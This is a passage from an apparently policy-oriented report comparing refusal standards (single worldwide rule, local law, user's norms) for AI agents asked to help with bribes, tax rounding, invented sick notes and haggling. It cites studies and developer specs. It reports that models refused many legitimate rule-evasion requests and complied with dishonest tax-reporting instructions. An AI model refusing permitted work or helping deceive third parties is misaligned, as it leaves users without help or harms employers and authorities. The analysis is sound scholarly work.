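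*Whose Norms?* also found that people agreed less about scenarios set in their own country than about foreign ones. They may know more about the exceptions at home and have simpler ideas about other countries. The models tracked this disagreement poorly. The highest correlation between their uncertainty and the participants' was .24. Asking a model to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender brought some models closer to the human answers and moved others further away. An agent that relies on "what Brazilians accept" will therefore miss much of the disagreement among Brazilians.

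The test allowed only two answers, so a model couldn't suggest a compromise. A real agent could tell the visitor from Niger that American waiters depend on tips and let him decide. Another limit is that the test was mainly in English.

### Requests to get round a rule

Users also ask agents to help them break rules, and the agent has to decide whether to refuse. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied how models respond to requests for help getting round rules that don't deserve obedience. They used a model to write 1,290 requests in the style of online forum posts and sent them to 18 model versions from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The rules came from governments, employers, landlords, schools, churches and others.

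The rules were defective in different ways. The examples that guided the writing include a workplace that bans red clothing for no reason and a city that makes residents sort recycling into five bins although it all goes to the same landfill. Others involve an authority with no right to make the rule, a rule that officials enforce against one street vendor but not the vendors next to him, and a sensible rule applied in an emergency. A control group consisted of sound, fairly applied rules that the user wanted to evade.

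The models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about defective rules, where the user had a good reason to break the rule, and 4.2% of the control requests. They didn't help more often partly because many requests involved risky information, such as how to get past a security system. But they still declined 59.6% of the requests that raised no such concern.

In 57.5% of the cases with a defective rule, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but in many of those cases they still didn't help. Recognising a bad rule evidently isn't enough to change what a model does. Extra reasoning didn't make GPT-5.4 help more often either. Its basic version assisted with 9.9% of the requests, and the version that reasons at length first assisted with 9.7%.

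The 75.4% figure for unhelpful answers should be read with caution because Pattison and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it offers only sympathy, general information or an official route. An official route is worthless to a journalist working under a dictatorship's censors. But if an agent declined to pay a customs officer $50 and drafted a letter to his supervisor instead, that would also count as a refusal, even though it is probably the best response.

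Models differed widely in how often they helped with requests about defective rules. The five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of them. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the control requests. The Philosophy of Computing Newsletter's *Blind Refusal*, a summary by two of the researchers, says that Claude and Gemini often consider whether the request is valid, whether the user is trustworthy and what might follow from helping. Two people in the same street with the same problem could therefore get opposite answers because they use different products.

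Most of the rules in this report's cases resemble those in the control group. It is reasonable to require people to declare £1,300 of income, or not to invent an illness, and a user who wants to keep the money has no special excuse. The 4.2% suggests that models would nearly always refuse such requests. In the tax experiment by Köbis and colleagues, however, models obeyed most instructions to declare nothing. This may be because those models were older, or because the requests were worded differently. In *Blind Refusal*, users openly ask how to evade a rule, whereas in the tax experiment they told an agent what to report. "Leave out the gardening" is closer to the requests in the tax experiment.

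The researchers also removed every request that required forgery or in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. That makes the result clearer, but it leaves out the disputed cases, and corner-cutting is disputed by definition. The category closest to corner-cutting is the dead letter, a law that nobody has enforced for decades and everyone ignores, such as an old ban on jaywalking. A ban that is a dead letter in one city may bring a fine in another, so a model can't judge the request without knowing where the user is.

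Pattison and colleagues did not set out to vary the user's country, and Köbis and colleagues didn't vary it either, so neither study can show whether a model would help a user in Manila with something it refuses to do for a user in Tokyo. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by sending a model the same request many times, changing only the city, and counting the refusals. They could then keep the city fixed and change the language, which would separate the effect of language from the effect of location.

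Such a test would need requests for which the right answer is known. Telling an employer about an invented cold is dishonest in every country covered here, so a model that wrote the message for users in one city and refused in another would probably be relying on a stereotype. The rules on whether an employee may leave £300 of gardening cash off her tax return differ between Britain and the United States, so a model that gave the same answer in both countries would be wrong in one.

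## Three refusal standards tested on the six cases

A refusal standard has to handle requests that deserve the same answer everywhere, like the invented cold, and requests whose answer depends on the country, like the undeclared gardening money. Each of the three standards does well on some of the six cases and badly on others. The provider, the company that offers the agent, has to choose one standard or a mixture before any user writes in.

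### One rule for every user

A single standard is the easiest to predict and test. The provider can send the same request from twenty cities and treat any difference between the answers as a fault. Users know what to expect when they travel, and the agent doesn't have to guess a user's culture, which language models do badly.

It also protects third parties equally. An employer in Nairobi loses a day's work to an invented cold just as one in Bergen does. If the agent wrote the message only in countries where surveys showed more tolerance of such lies, employers there would lose protection because of how other people in their country answered a survey.

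The standard works best on the cases that involve a lie. An invented shop, a forged certificate and £1,300 of hidden income each harm someone in every country covered here. A flat refusal also does the user little harm, since the agent can nearly always offer an honest way to reach the same goal.

A single worldwide standard works badly for gift limits. If the provider applied the American limit of $20 everywhere, the agent would refuse to send a fruit box that South Korean law permits. If it applied the Japanese ban, an American supplier couldn't give a federal employee a $15 mug. A limit high enough to allow Korean beef at Chuseok would let the agent break the law in Washington and Tokyo.

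Tax rounding raises the same difficulty with very small sums. A strict rule that every figure must be as accurate as possible would require the agent to round to the nearest pound. The British taxpayer in the earlier example would then lose 38p instead of gaining £1.02, and the agent would have spared HMRC a loss that HMRC itself invites on its form.

Defenders of a single standard can answer that this rule was too specific. "Never tell a tax authority anything it would regard as untrue" lets the British user round down and still stops her from hiding the gardening. That is a good answer, but it makes the standard less simple, because the agent now has to look up what each authority accepts. "Never try to buy an official's decision" also gives the right result on gifts in most countries, but only if the agent can judge why someone is sending the hamper.

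The harder objection is that a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, will probably choose the rule. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, warns that people outside the West may see a global ethics for AI as a new form of colonialism, and that their governments may block it. He argues that appeals to human rights don't fully answer this charge, because some cultures give more weight to the community than to the individual's rights.

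One reply is to look for a minimum standard that everyone shares. The theologian Hans Küng proposed one based on human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. But Coeckelbergh notes that people have used dignity to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly, and an agent can't use it to decide how much fruit an official may accept. For corner-cutting, a minimum may be easier to find. Cheating on taxes has majority support in none of the 24 countries that King's College London compared, so a worldwide refusal to help with it would impose on few people a view that most of their neighbours reject.

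A provider also has to choose a rule for every user in the world, even if that rule is "follow the local law" or "follow the user's culture", and a government or a user could object to either. The charge of imperialism is therefore much stronger against a strict, detailed single standard than against a short one.

### The law where the act takes place

Under the local-law standard, the provider relies on decisions that parliaments, ministries and courts have already made, usually in public and after weighing the interests of several sides. In many countries, people disadvantaged by a decision can sue or vote the government out. A software company has no comparable authority. The law also sets exact thresholds that a general principle can't, such as 50,000 won, £1,000 or the fourth day of an illness, and anybody can check the agent's answer against the published text.

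This makes it the best of the three standards for taxes, for the rules on when an employee needs a certificate, and for gifts to officials. At the port it works only if the agent follows every applicable law, since a payment can be legal in one country and a crime in another. It gives little guidance on haggling, because the law mostly doesn't prohibit false claims about one's own price limit. It also misses many favours, such as a manager at a private company giving a friend's son an internship.

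The agent may not know where the user is. A woman in Leeds whose employer routes its internet traffic through Frankfurt will appear to be in Germany, and someone else may claim to live in a country with looser rules. But the user's location often doesn't matter, because the task itself indicates which country's rules apply. A tax return names the authority that will receive it, a sick-leave message goes to an employer under a particular contract, and a present needs a delivery address. A user can lie about being in Lisbon, but a hamper for an official won't arrive if he gives a false address. When nothing needs delivering, as in a request for advice, the agent has less to go on, but it can answer conditionally, for example with the rule for someone working in Germany.

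Some laws don't deserve obedience, but an agent that strictly followed local law would obey them anyway. In the tests by Pattison and colleagues, models helped most often (32.9% of requests) when the rule came from a body without authority, and least often (22.7%) when the rule was sound but the user had a good reason to break it. Such an agent would refuse every one of these requests in which the rule was a law.

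Pattison and colleagues also worry about where people will learn to get round absurd rules. Public forums have long collected this advice, but if people ask models in private instead and the models refuse, the forums will stop growing and nothing will replace them.

A defender of the standard can reply that legal systems offer remedies, such as appeals, exemptions and complaints, and that an agent can use them very well. That answer is reasonable where courts are independent, but it fails where the people who made the rule also hear the appeal. Still, the objection is weaker than it seems for the six cases, because few of the laws involved are ones an agent might justifiably disobey. It would be hard to argue that a cap on presents to officials or a tax on £300 of profit is unjust.

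Laws that hardly anyone obeys are a more common problem. Wendt reports in *The Conduct of Politics* (2026) that the philosopher Mario Juarez-Garcia suggests widespread evasion may be a sign of a bad law, as it was when the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s. But people also evade good laws where nobody checks, for example by doing undeclared cash work, so an agent can't tell whether a law is bad just from how many people break it.

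The written rule can also be a poor description of what an office does. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett compared the official times for procedures, taken from the World Bank's Doing Business project, with the times firms reported. The official times did not predict the reported ones, and the gap was wider where the formal rules were more burdensome. An agent that quoted an importer the official five days could therefore badly mislead her. It needs to know the law to decide what to refuse, but it also needs information about practice to tell her what to expect.

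Finally, an act can be legal and still shabby. An agent that refused only what the law forbids would write a message claiming illness to get a user out of a friend's party, and would falsely tell a trusting seller that 70 was the buyer's limit. The defence is that the law deliberately leaves these matters alone and that a provider should not police manners. That argument is persuasive when a buyer keeps quiet about what a photograph is worth, but much less so when the agent itself writes a false statement to someone who has no reason to doubt it.

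### What people like the user accept

The case for the user's-norms standard is that the same act can mean different things in different countries. An envelope of cash at a Korean funeral expresses sympathy, and the first price in a Moroccan market is an opening offer. An agent that refused to take part in either would be of little use to people there and would sometimes insult them. Coeckelbergh describes a pluralist tradition, associated with the information ethicists Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, that looks for shared values through dialogue while allowing for different practices. It draws on the idea that no single culture is complete, which is especially relevant to an agent whose makers come from a few cities.

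Of the six cases, this standard suits haggling best, because the meaning of the words depends on convention. It also helps with presents, since the law sets only an upper limit, while the client expects fruit at Chuseok and would notice if none came.

With customs officers and tax returns, the standard's answer depends on whether "acceptable" means common or approved. If the agent follows common practice, it will pay the officer wherever most importers pay, and will treat the victims of corruption as if they supported it. If it follows approved practice, it will mostly refuse, because people who live with corruption often disapprove of it, as the Greek survey showed. Approved practice is the better reading, but it gives much the same answers as the law on bribes and taxes, and there is very little data about what people approve of when it comes to haggling and sick notes.

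People can also approve of a custom because they don't see whom it harms. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, recalls his student job as night manager of a burger restaurant in Florida. A policeman often drove by around 10:30 p.m., as the staff were counting the takings, and they gave him free coffee and a fried apple pie. When the owner found out, he was angry that they hadn't added a burger and fries. Everyone at the counter liked the arrangement, but a burglar who knew about it could plan a robbery elsewhere in town at 10:30, and the people there had no say in the arrangement.

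People within a country also disagree about corner-cutting. Young and old Britons, for example, have very different views on fare-dodging, so an agent that followed the national average would misjudge both. Migrants would be even harder to judge. A woman who left a country partly because she was sick of paying officials would not want an agent to offer to pay one for her.

Asking the user what she finds acceptable solves the problem of the dissenter, but an agent that refuses only what she condemns will refuse almost nothing she asks for. The standard therefore has to rest on the opinion of some group, and somebody has to decide which one. Her country, town, generation and religious community may all have different opinions.

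A user can also invent the custom. Coeckelbergh writes that cultural differences "should not be used as an excuse" for giving up on common ethics, and users are more tempted to use them that way when one sentence about local tradition is enough to get the agent's help. Models often accept false claims about customs. An agent can check a claim about the law against a statute, but most customs have no such text.

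The last objection is that a user's norms can't make it fair to mislead someone who doesn't share them. A user from a town where everyone bluffs may be writing to a seller who has never haggled. Defenders can reply that the agent should rely only on norms that both sides share. This is the best version of the standard, but it changes the role of norms from excusing a lie to helping the agent work out whether the listener will take the words literally. If the agent can't find out, it should write something that is true either way.

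### When officials keep the money

The most serious argument for breaking rules in some countries is that the institutions behind them have failed. An importer who refuses to pay a bribe does the public no good if the office is corrupt anyway, and a taxpayer may reasonably resent funding a minister's villa.

The argument comes from the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. An economy reaches its best outcome only if several conditions all hold. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition can't be met, meeting all the others may not be the best remaining option. Suppose a monopolist pollutes a town's river and, because it charges too much, sells too little. Breaking up the monopoly would lower prices, but it would also increase output and pollution, and the town could end up worse off.

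Aidt's survey *Economic Analysis of Corruption* describes how economists have applied this to bribes. In an example from the early 1960s, Chile and Brazil both froze food prices during high inflation. Chilean officials enforced the freeze, and food production stagnated. Corrupt Brazilian officials undermined it, and production rose, which benefited consumers.

Suppose an office issues one licence a day, and three firms apply in this order: a bakery that loses 20 for each day it waits, a workshop that loses 50, and a factory that loses 400. If the official serves them in order of arrival, the total loss is 20 × 1 + 50 × 2 + 400 × 3 = 1,320. If the official serves the highest briber first, the factory goes first and the bakery last, and the total is 400 × 1 + 50 × 2 + 20 × 3 = 560. The bribes themselves only move money from the firms to the official, so the economy as a whole gains 760. In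 the general version that the economist Francis Lui worked out in 1985, the official has no wish to slow the queue down, because fewer people would then join it and pay.

Powdthavee uses the theory to separate moral questions that depend on whether institutions work, such as bribery and tax evasion, from those that don't, such as deceiving a friend. The argument may therefore apply to the customs officer, the tax return and the cousin in the housing office. It doesn't excuse an invented shop or, in most jobs, an invented cold, because the seller and the employer haven't failed anybody.

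Even for taxes, corruption alone doesn't justify evasion. If officials steal 40% of the revenue, someone who hides 100 of tax keeps 40 from thieves and 60 from schools and clinics. If she is poor, keeping the 100 may well do more good than the 60 would have done in public services. If she is comfortable, it probably won't unless she donates the money, which people who don't declare their gardening income don't usually plan to do.

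### Does each payment keep the failure going?

The standard reply is that the theory takes the failure as fixed. Aidt calls this its most fundamental weakness, because corrupt officials may have created or kept the obstacle to collect bribes. In the queue example, if the official learns that people pay more when the wait is longer, he may issue a licence only every third day. Even with the factory first, the total loss is then 400 × 3 + 50 × 6 + 20 × 9 = 1,680, which is more than in the honest queue.

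*On the contingent vice of corruption* (Munger 2018) gives a similar example. A state telephone company normally takes six months to install a line, but a crew will come the next day for a small bribe. At first, the bribes get lines to the people who value them most. Then the company announces a compulsory two-year wait, which makes people willing to pay more to skip it. Jobs that bring in bribes also become valuable, so people pay to get them. Munger quotes an Indian contractor who told the *New York Times* that the bribe for a junior engineer's post was 10 million rupees. An engineer who has paid that much will fight any reform that ends the bribes. Munger concludes that bribes can improve a bad system in the short run but make it harder to reform in the long run.

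Evidence from firms supports the reply more than the original argument. If bribes sped up approvals, firms asked for them should wait less, especially firms that lose most by waiting and firms in the most heavily regulated countries. Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers tested these predictions in *Deals and Delays*, using World Bank surveys of firms in 107 countries. According to Brookings' *Does Bribery Speed Up Bureaucracy?*, a summary by one of the three, firms that officials had asked for a bribe waited about 1.5 times as long as other firms for a construction permit, an operating licence or an electricity connection, and 1.2 to 1.4 times as long at customs. The pattern held when they compared different applications by the same firm, so it doesn't arise just because slow or unlucky firms attract demands.

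The comparison is between firms that faced a bribe demand and firms that didn't, so it can't show what happens to a firm that faces a demand and refuses. The importer has to decide whether to refuse. She may still get her container sooner by paying, even though the port as a whole is slower because officers can ask for bribes.

Studies of whole economies point the same way on average. *Corruption and Economic Growth* (Campos, Dimova and Saleh, 2016) combined 460 estimates from 41 studies and found that corruption reduced growth, even after allowing for journals' strong bias towards publishing certain results. However, research at Toronto Metropolitan University found that where institutions are weak, corruption can do less harm to innovation, or even help it. But foreign firms in developing countries may gain from corruption while local firms that want to compete abroad lose, so the benefit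 tends to leave the country that tolerates the bribes.

None of this settles what one person should do, because one person's refusal changes nothing. Wendt treats this as a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if nobody paid, but each payer can reasonably expect the others to carry on. He tentatively concludes that paying may be permissible if the gain is reasonable and there is no other way to get it. Taking the money is much harder to justify, since the official could do the job without it.

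This excuse fits an AI agent badly, because a provider that lets its agent pay the $50 makes that decision for every importer who uses it, not just one. If a fifth of the containers at a port belong to its users, its policy alone could noticeably change what officers earn by asking for payments. Wendt cites the political scientist Bo Rothstein's view that small reforms can't dislodge systemic corruption because too few people believe that others will stop. A rule that stops thousands of payments on the same day comes closer to the sudden change that Rothstein thinks necessary. However, no provider has shown that such a rule would work, and users could still pay in cash.

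An agent is also better than most people at finding alternatives, which weakens the claim that none exist. Wendt mentions that where several offices can issue the same permit, applicants can avoid officials who ask for bribes. An agent can search for such an office in a few minutes.

The refusal is hardest to defend when the stakes are high and the sum is small. Suppose a nurse at a public hospital won't weigh and examine a sick baby until the mother pays her the price of a meal. The mother does nothing wrong by paying, and the long-run effect on hospital corruption is a poor reason to make her baby wait. Most such payments are in cash, so the agent will rarely have to decide. If it does, it should treat the threat to the baby's health the same way as the threat of violence at the port.

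### A Brazilian in Germany and a firm in Japan

Rafael, an illustrator from Recife, has lived in Cologne for six years and works freelance for a games publisher in Osaka. In early December he writes to his AI agent in Portuguese: "I won't finish the drawings by Friday. Tell Ms Mori I'm ill. For the next job ask for 4,000 euros and say another client has offered me 3,800. And send her a nice present, about 60 euros." He isn't ill, and there is no other client. Ms Mori will choose this month who illustrates the next job.

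His language is a poor first clue for the agent, since people in Portugal, Angola and Mozambique speak Portuguese too. His invoices show that he is based in Germany. Under European Union rules, German law normally governs a service contract if the provider lives there, unless the parties have chosen another law. His nationality matters less, because Brazil's criminal code can generally apply to its citizens' crimes abroad only if the act is also a crime where they committed it.

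In the invented-illness case, an agent with a single rule against deceiving third parties declines. Under the local-law standard, the answer depends on Rafael's contract, because he isn't an employee and the German rules on sick leave and dismissal don't apply. If the contract sets a penalty for late work but waives it for illness, the lie could be fraud. If there is no penalty, the lie probably breaks no law, and an agent that followed only the law would write it.

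Under the user's-norms standard, the agent has to decide whose norms count. Rafael may say that in Recife a kind excuse is more polite than admitting he is behind. He may be right, or he may not want to admit it. After six years in Cologne, he may not know whether his own view is the one from Recife or the one from Cologne. Either way, Ms Mori will take the message at face value, and she might tell her team to leave him alone for a week instead of hiring someone to finish the drawings.

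The invented offer is an easier case. German law lets a party cancel a contract it was deliberately deceived into making, and a false rival bid could qualify as such deceit, so the local-law standard and the single standard both favour refusal. No survey has measured whether Brazilians approve of inventing a rival bid, and even if they do, Ms Mori might not recognise it as an accepted bargaining tactic.

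Whether the present is acceptable depends on its timing. Japan's ban covers national officials, so it doesn't apply to Ms Mori, who works for a private firm, though her company may have its own policy. December is a customary time in Japan to give presents to business contacts. But German criminal law forbids giving a company's employee a benefit in return for unfair preference, and it covers competition abroad. A €60 box that arrives while she is choosing between illustrators could look like such a benefit. A standard based on the user's culture would also miss the custom that would explain the present, because it is Ms Mori's custom and not Rafael's.

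The agent can tell Ms Mori that the drawings will be four days late, attach the finished ones and ask whether the delay causes a problem. It can ask for €4,000 and show her what the last job involved. It can order the present for delivery after she has chosen, if her company allows it. These actions are lawful in both countries, the agent's statements are true whatever the reader's customs, and Rafael gives up very little.

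### A looser rival a click away

Rafael could also ask a different agent. In tests by Pattison and colleagues, Grok 4 was much more likely than other models to help users evade sound rules, so a user who tries several agents may well find a more permissive one.

In a made-up example, 100 users ask a strict agent to report an invented cold to their employers. Fifty write the message themselves, 30 give up the idea and 20 move to a rival. Employers avoid 30 false absences but pay the provider nothing for this, and the provider loses 20 customers and all their other business. The real numbers would differ, but the company that refuses would still bear the cost while others benefit. A manager there can reason, like the importer at the port, that being the only one to refuse changes nothing.

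The pressure to relax refusals isn't equal for the three standards. It is greatest for a strict single standard, which refuses some lawful acts, so a rival that helps a British user round her income down is offering a better product. The local-law standard is easier to maintain, since a user who switches agents to hide income still faces the same tax authority. The user's-norms standard has no fixed limit, so each complaint that "everyone here does this" is a reason to relax a little, until the agent does whatever users ask.

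Several things limit the pressure. Switching agents is harder than switching chatbots once the agent has access to someone's calendar, email and bank account. Many refusals also come with a useful alternative. The user in Leeds who wanted to hide her gardening income can save most of the tax lawfully, so she has little reason to leave over the rest. Companies that buy agents for their staff may even prefer a strict one, because British and Australian law can hold them responsible for bribes that others pay on their behalf. The pressure is probably strongest from individuals with small dishonest requests, which make up most corner-cutting.

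### Where the standards agree and where they split

For this comparison, we assume a strict single standard, under which the agent never sends officials presents or payments, never writes anything literally untrue, and never asks for someone to be put ahead of others. We also assume that the user's-norms standard means approved practice.

On that basis, the three standards agree when nobody is deceived or pushed aside, and when somebody is deceived or pushed aside without having accepted it. They disagree mostly when the third party, or the law that protects it, already allows for the act. HMRC tells people to round in their own favour, an experienced seller discounts the buyer's first "limit", and Korean law lets officials accept the fruit. The strict rule ignores this acceptance, while the other two take account of it in different ways.

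| Request | Strict single standard | Local-law standard | User's-norms standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit box worth 126,000 won for a South Korean official at Chuseok | Decline | Help | Help | Split |
| $50 in cash to a customs officer where the law forbids it | Decline | Decline | Probably decline, though many importers pay | Mostly agree |
| False claim that 70 is the buyer's limit | Decline | Help in most places | Help if both sides are used to haggling | Split |
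| Invented rival offer | Decline | Decline where it could be fraud or deceit | Unclear, for lack of surveys | Partly agree |
| Rounding income down on a British paper tax return | Decline | Help | Help | Split |
| Leaving £1,300 of income off a British return | Decline | Decline | Decline | Agree |
| Message to an employer about a real cold | Help | Help | Help | Agree |
| Message to an employer about an invented cold | Decline | Decline | Probably decline, though about two in five Britons would fake an illness | Mostly agree |
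| Asking a cousin in the housing office which documents people forget | Help | Help | Help | Agree |
| Asking the cousin for a flat ahead of other families | Decline | Decline | Probably decline, even where connections are common | Mostly agree |

*What an agent would do under each standard.*

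## Combined rules and what AI developers have published

Multinational companies had to choose between the three standards long before AI agents existed. They can apply head office's rules everywhere, follow each country's law, or let their staff follow local practice. Most large companies mix the three, and business ethicists have tried to work out how best to combine them.

### Worldwide minimums and local freedom

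In *Values in Tension* (1996), the American business ethicist Thomas Donaldson took a position between adopting local standards abroad and keeping those used at home. He argued that some activities are wrong everywhere because they violate a few core values, such as respect for human dignity and basic rights, and that managers should respect local traditions within those limits. One of his examples was gift-giving in Japanese business, which many Western executives first took for bribery. Most of their companies later accepted the custom and set separate gift limits for Japan.

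*Inverting Donaldson's Framework* (2015) summarises Donaldson's distinction between two kinds of conflict between home and host countries. In a conflict of relative development, norms differ because the countries are at different stages of economic development. Managers should then ask whether people at home would accept the practice if their own country were at the same stage. In a conflict of culture, the difference doesn't come from economic development. Managers may then follow the local custom only if it breaches no core value and they can't do business there without it. The second condition seems too strict for small courtesies. It would usually rule out a gift of fruit, for example, because a company can usually sell laboratory equipment without one.

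Donaldson and Dunfee (1995) went further in *Integrative Social Contracts Theory* because they thought business ethics lacked a theory precise enough for detailed cases, such as moving a factory. Their theory starts from an imaginary agreement. Freeman and Harris (2009) describe the theory's main principles as ones people might accept behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Donaldson and Dunfee call these principles hypernorms, which every community must respect. Everything else belongs to moral free space, where each community sets its own norms.

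A local norm also has to be "authentic", which means that most members of the community both follow it (common practice) and approve of it (approved practice). Members must be free to object or leave. If most importers bribe customs officers but most resent doing so, paying isn't an authentic norm, so it fails the theory's test even without a hypernorm against bribery.

Suppose a Canadian supplier wants to send a 100,000-won fruit box at Chuseok to the purchasing manager of a private factory in Busan. The supplier first identifies the community, which is roughly the buyers and suppliers in that trade in South Korea. The supplier then asks whether the norm is authentic. It is authentic if most suppliers send fruit in autumn, most buyers think it polite, and nobody loses business by opting out.

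The supplier then checks the custom against the hypernorms. A plausible hypernorm is that people who decide on someone else's behalf must not sell the decision. Sending fruit to every client each autumn probably respects that, but sending a manager a watch worth 2 million won in the week they award a contract doesn't, even if many suppliers do it.

The last step matters if two communities disagree. The Canadian company may have its own norm, such as a limit of 50 Canadian dollars on presents, and the fruit costs about twice that. Under Donaldson and Dunfee's rules of thumb, a community's norm applies if the transaction stays within that community and does no serious harm outside it. Otherwise, the wider community's norm tends to carry more weight. The fruit can therefore be sent under the Korean norm unless it would deny rival suppliers a fair hearing.

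The theory depends on hypernorms, but there is no agreed list of them, and Donaldson and Dunfee never published a complete one. They suggested presuming that a hypernorm exists if at least two kinds of evidence support it, such as the laws of many countries, international agreements and the teachings of major religions. For facilitation payments, national laws and the OECD's advice together are enough to presume a hypernorm against them, but the American and Australian exceptions are evidence against one, so two careful people could apply this test and reach opposite conclusions.

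The list may also be too short. *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination* (2015) tested the theory on companies in countries hostile to equality between men and women. It found no hypernorm in Donaldson and Dunfee's work up to then that prohibited even the most blatant sex discrimination where local norms tolerate it. A longer list could cover such cases, but some communities would reject the additions, and the claim that everyone would agree to the hypernorms would look weaker.

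*The Enduring Potential of Justified Hypernorms* defends a revised version in which hypernorms get their authority from discussion among the people they affect. Such discussion can justify a hypernorm in a way that evidence from treaties and religions can't. It helps an AI agent only if people have held the discussion before the agent receives a request.

The disagreement between communities matters less for corner-cutting than for discrimination, because few would defend deceiving someone to take their money or their place in a queue. Communities disagree about smaller things, such as whether a polite excuse or an opening price counts as deception.

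### Company rules that apply everywhere

Some companies have in effect written their own list of hypernorms, which often includes a ban on facilitation payments. Shell's business principles treat these payments as bribes and forbid them throughout the group, so its American subsidiaries can't use an exception that American law allows. Rules on gifts are usually looser, with limits that vary by country and managers who can approve gifts above them. A typical code of conduct therefore already combines fixed rules with flexible ones.

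A worldwide ban is easy to explain. Staff don't have to work out whether a clerk's act is "routine" or an amount "minor", or remember which country's law covers the person approving the payment.

The ban can also be expensive. Suppose a company imports 500 containers a year and officers ask for $50 on one in ten. Paying costs $2,500 a year. If each refusal means ten days of storage at $80 a day, refusing costs $40,000. But officers may learn from the company's behaviour. If it always pays, they may ask for $50 on every container, or $25,000 a year. If it never pays and they come to hold up only five containers a year, storage costs $4,000. The ban saves money only if officers give up, which is more likely with a large importer than with a small one.

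Local staff bear much of the burden in the meantime. A manager whose bonus depends on delivery dates may pay out of her own pocket, or let a broker hide the payment in an invoice, which leaves the company with both a bribe and a false record. A ban works better if head office also allows more time and a larger storage budget. An AI provider that bans these payments is in an easier position than head office, because the user bears the consequences of the delay.

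Companies also need a rule for when their own policy and local law differ. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, applies the stricter of its own policy and the law of each country where a merchant sells, according to ConductAtlas' *Global Applicability and Local Law Compliance*. This is a sensible way to combine prohibitions, but it doesn't help with British tax rounding, where the law invites people to do something and the question is whether a company rule should stop them.

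### What OpenAI publishes about law and culture

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The first version, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented in May 2024, included the instruction to "respect social norms and applicable law". OpenAI's Joanne Jang soon raised a difficulty with this in an interview that The Verge Today reproduces, asking, "if models should follow the law, whose law?"

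The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises that in the company's own consumer products, adapting a model to a place will never override any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. Guidelines are the weakest of the five levels of authority listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), below root, system, developer and user. Local custom can therefore change only the weakest defaults in these products, while local law can change more.

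OpenAI explained the policy on 6 February 2026 in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. It wants its systems to be locally relevant, which includes "respecting local laws, and reflecting cultural norms and values". Some limits apply in every country, such as a ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. ChatGPT may adapt its language or tone to a country, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT should tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI was testing a version built around the local curriculum with students in Estonia.

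All of this concerns what a model tells people. The February page has no rule for an agent that sends a gift or fills in a tax return, and it doesn't answer Jang's question for a user in one country who acts in another.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. The new text rests on five values, and one of them, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also added a default on following social norms. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model's responses should suit the user's language and culture, based on the user's own feedback and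 context.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions line by line. He found that the worldwide limits were unchanged, but that the description of root-level rules, which no user or developer can override, now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". He thinks this change is a mistake because the earlier wording stressed preventing physical harm. The hardest part for an agent at a customs office is still working out which laws are applicable.

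Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in the new Spec that closely resembles the invented cold. A user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service replies that only bereaved passengers are exempt. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, a pregnant user wants to move a work lunch to a different restaurant, and the model tells her colleagues only that she has dietary restrictions. In these examples the model may keep information private but may not make it up, and the same distinction separates not naming one's top price from naming a false one.

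These texts describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

OpenAI has also asked the public what the rules should be. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and found that they largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed some of it where they didn't. That is a reasonable start, but a sample this size can't reveal much about any one country, since even 20 countries would have had only about 50 respondents each on average.

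### Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic published the current version of what it calls Claude's constitution, an 84-page document, on 21 January 2026, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The constitution asks Claude to be more honest than many people expect of each other, avoiding even white lies, and not to deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. A Claude agent that followed it would decline to report an invented cold, whichever country it was working in.

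The ban on white lies also shows why it matters who writes an AI's constitution. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that specific groups of people write these documents, so the resulting models may reflect those groups' cultural perspectives. Someone who finds a kind excuse more polite than a blunt refusal might see the ban as one culture's idea of honesty. That complaint is fair if the excuse spares a friend's feelings, but weaker if it harms an employer.

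The constitution covers Claude's main, generally available models. Anthropic notes that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document. These might include a version built for one government, so a user can't assume that every Claude model follows the constitution.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, leaves the choice of standard to those who use its R1 model. It released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence that lets anyone run and modify the model. The licence has no terms on local law, culture or how the model should behave. ConductAtlas interprets it as making deployers responsible for ensuring that R1's output complies with applicable laws. Under the licence, a company in Nairobi can adapt R1 to Kenyan law without asking DeepSeek, and another company can remove the model's refusals altogether.

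OpenAI also passes some responsibility to users. Its European terms require them to "comply with all applicable laws", according to ConductAtlas. This may protect OpenAI in a dispute, but a manager who wants to send $50 to the port often doesn't know which laws apply to her, and the agent is better placed to look them up.

### A combined procedure

The procedure proposed below combines parts of these sources. No developer or scholar named here has published it in this form.

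| Question | What the agent does | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
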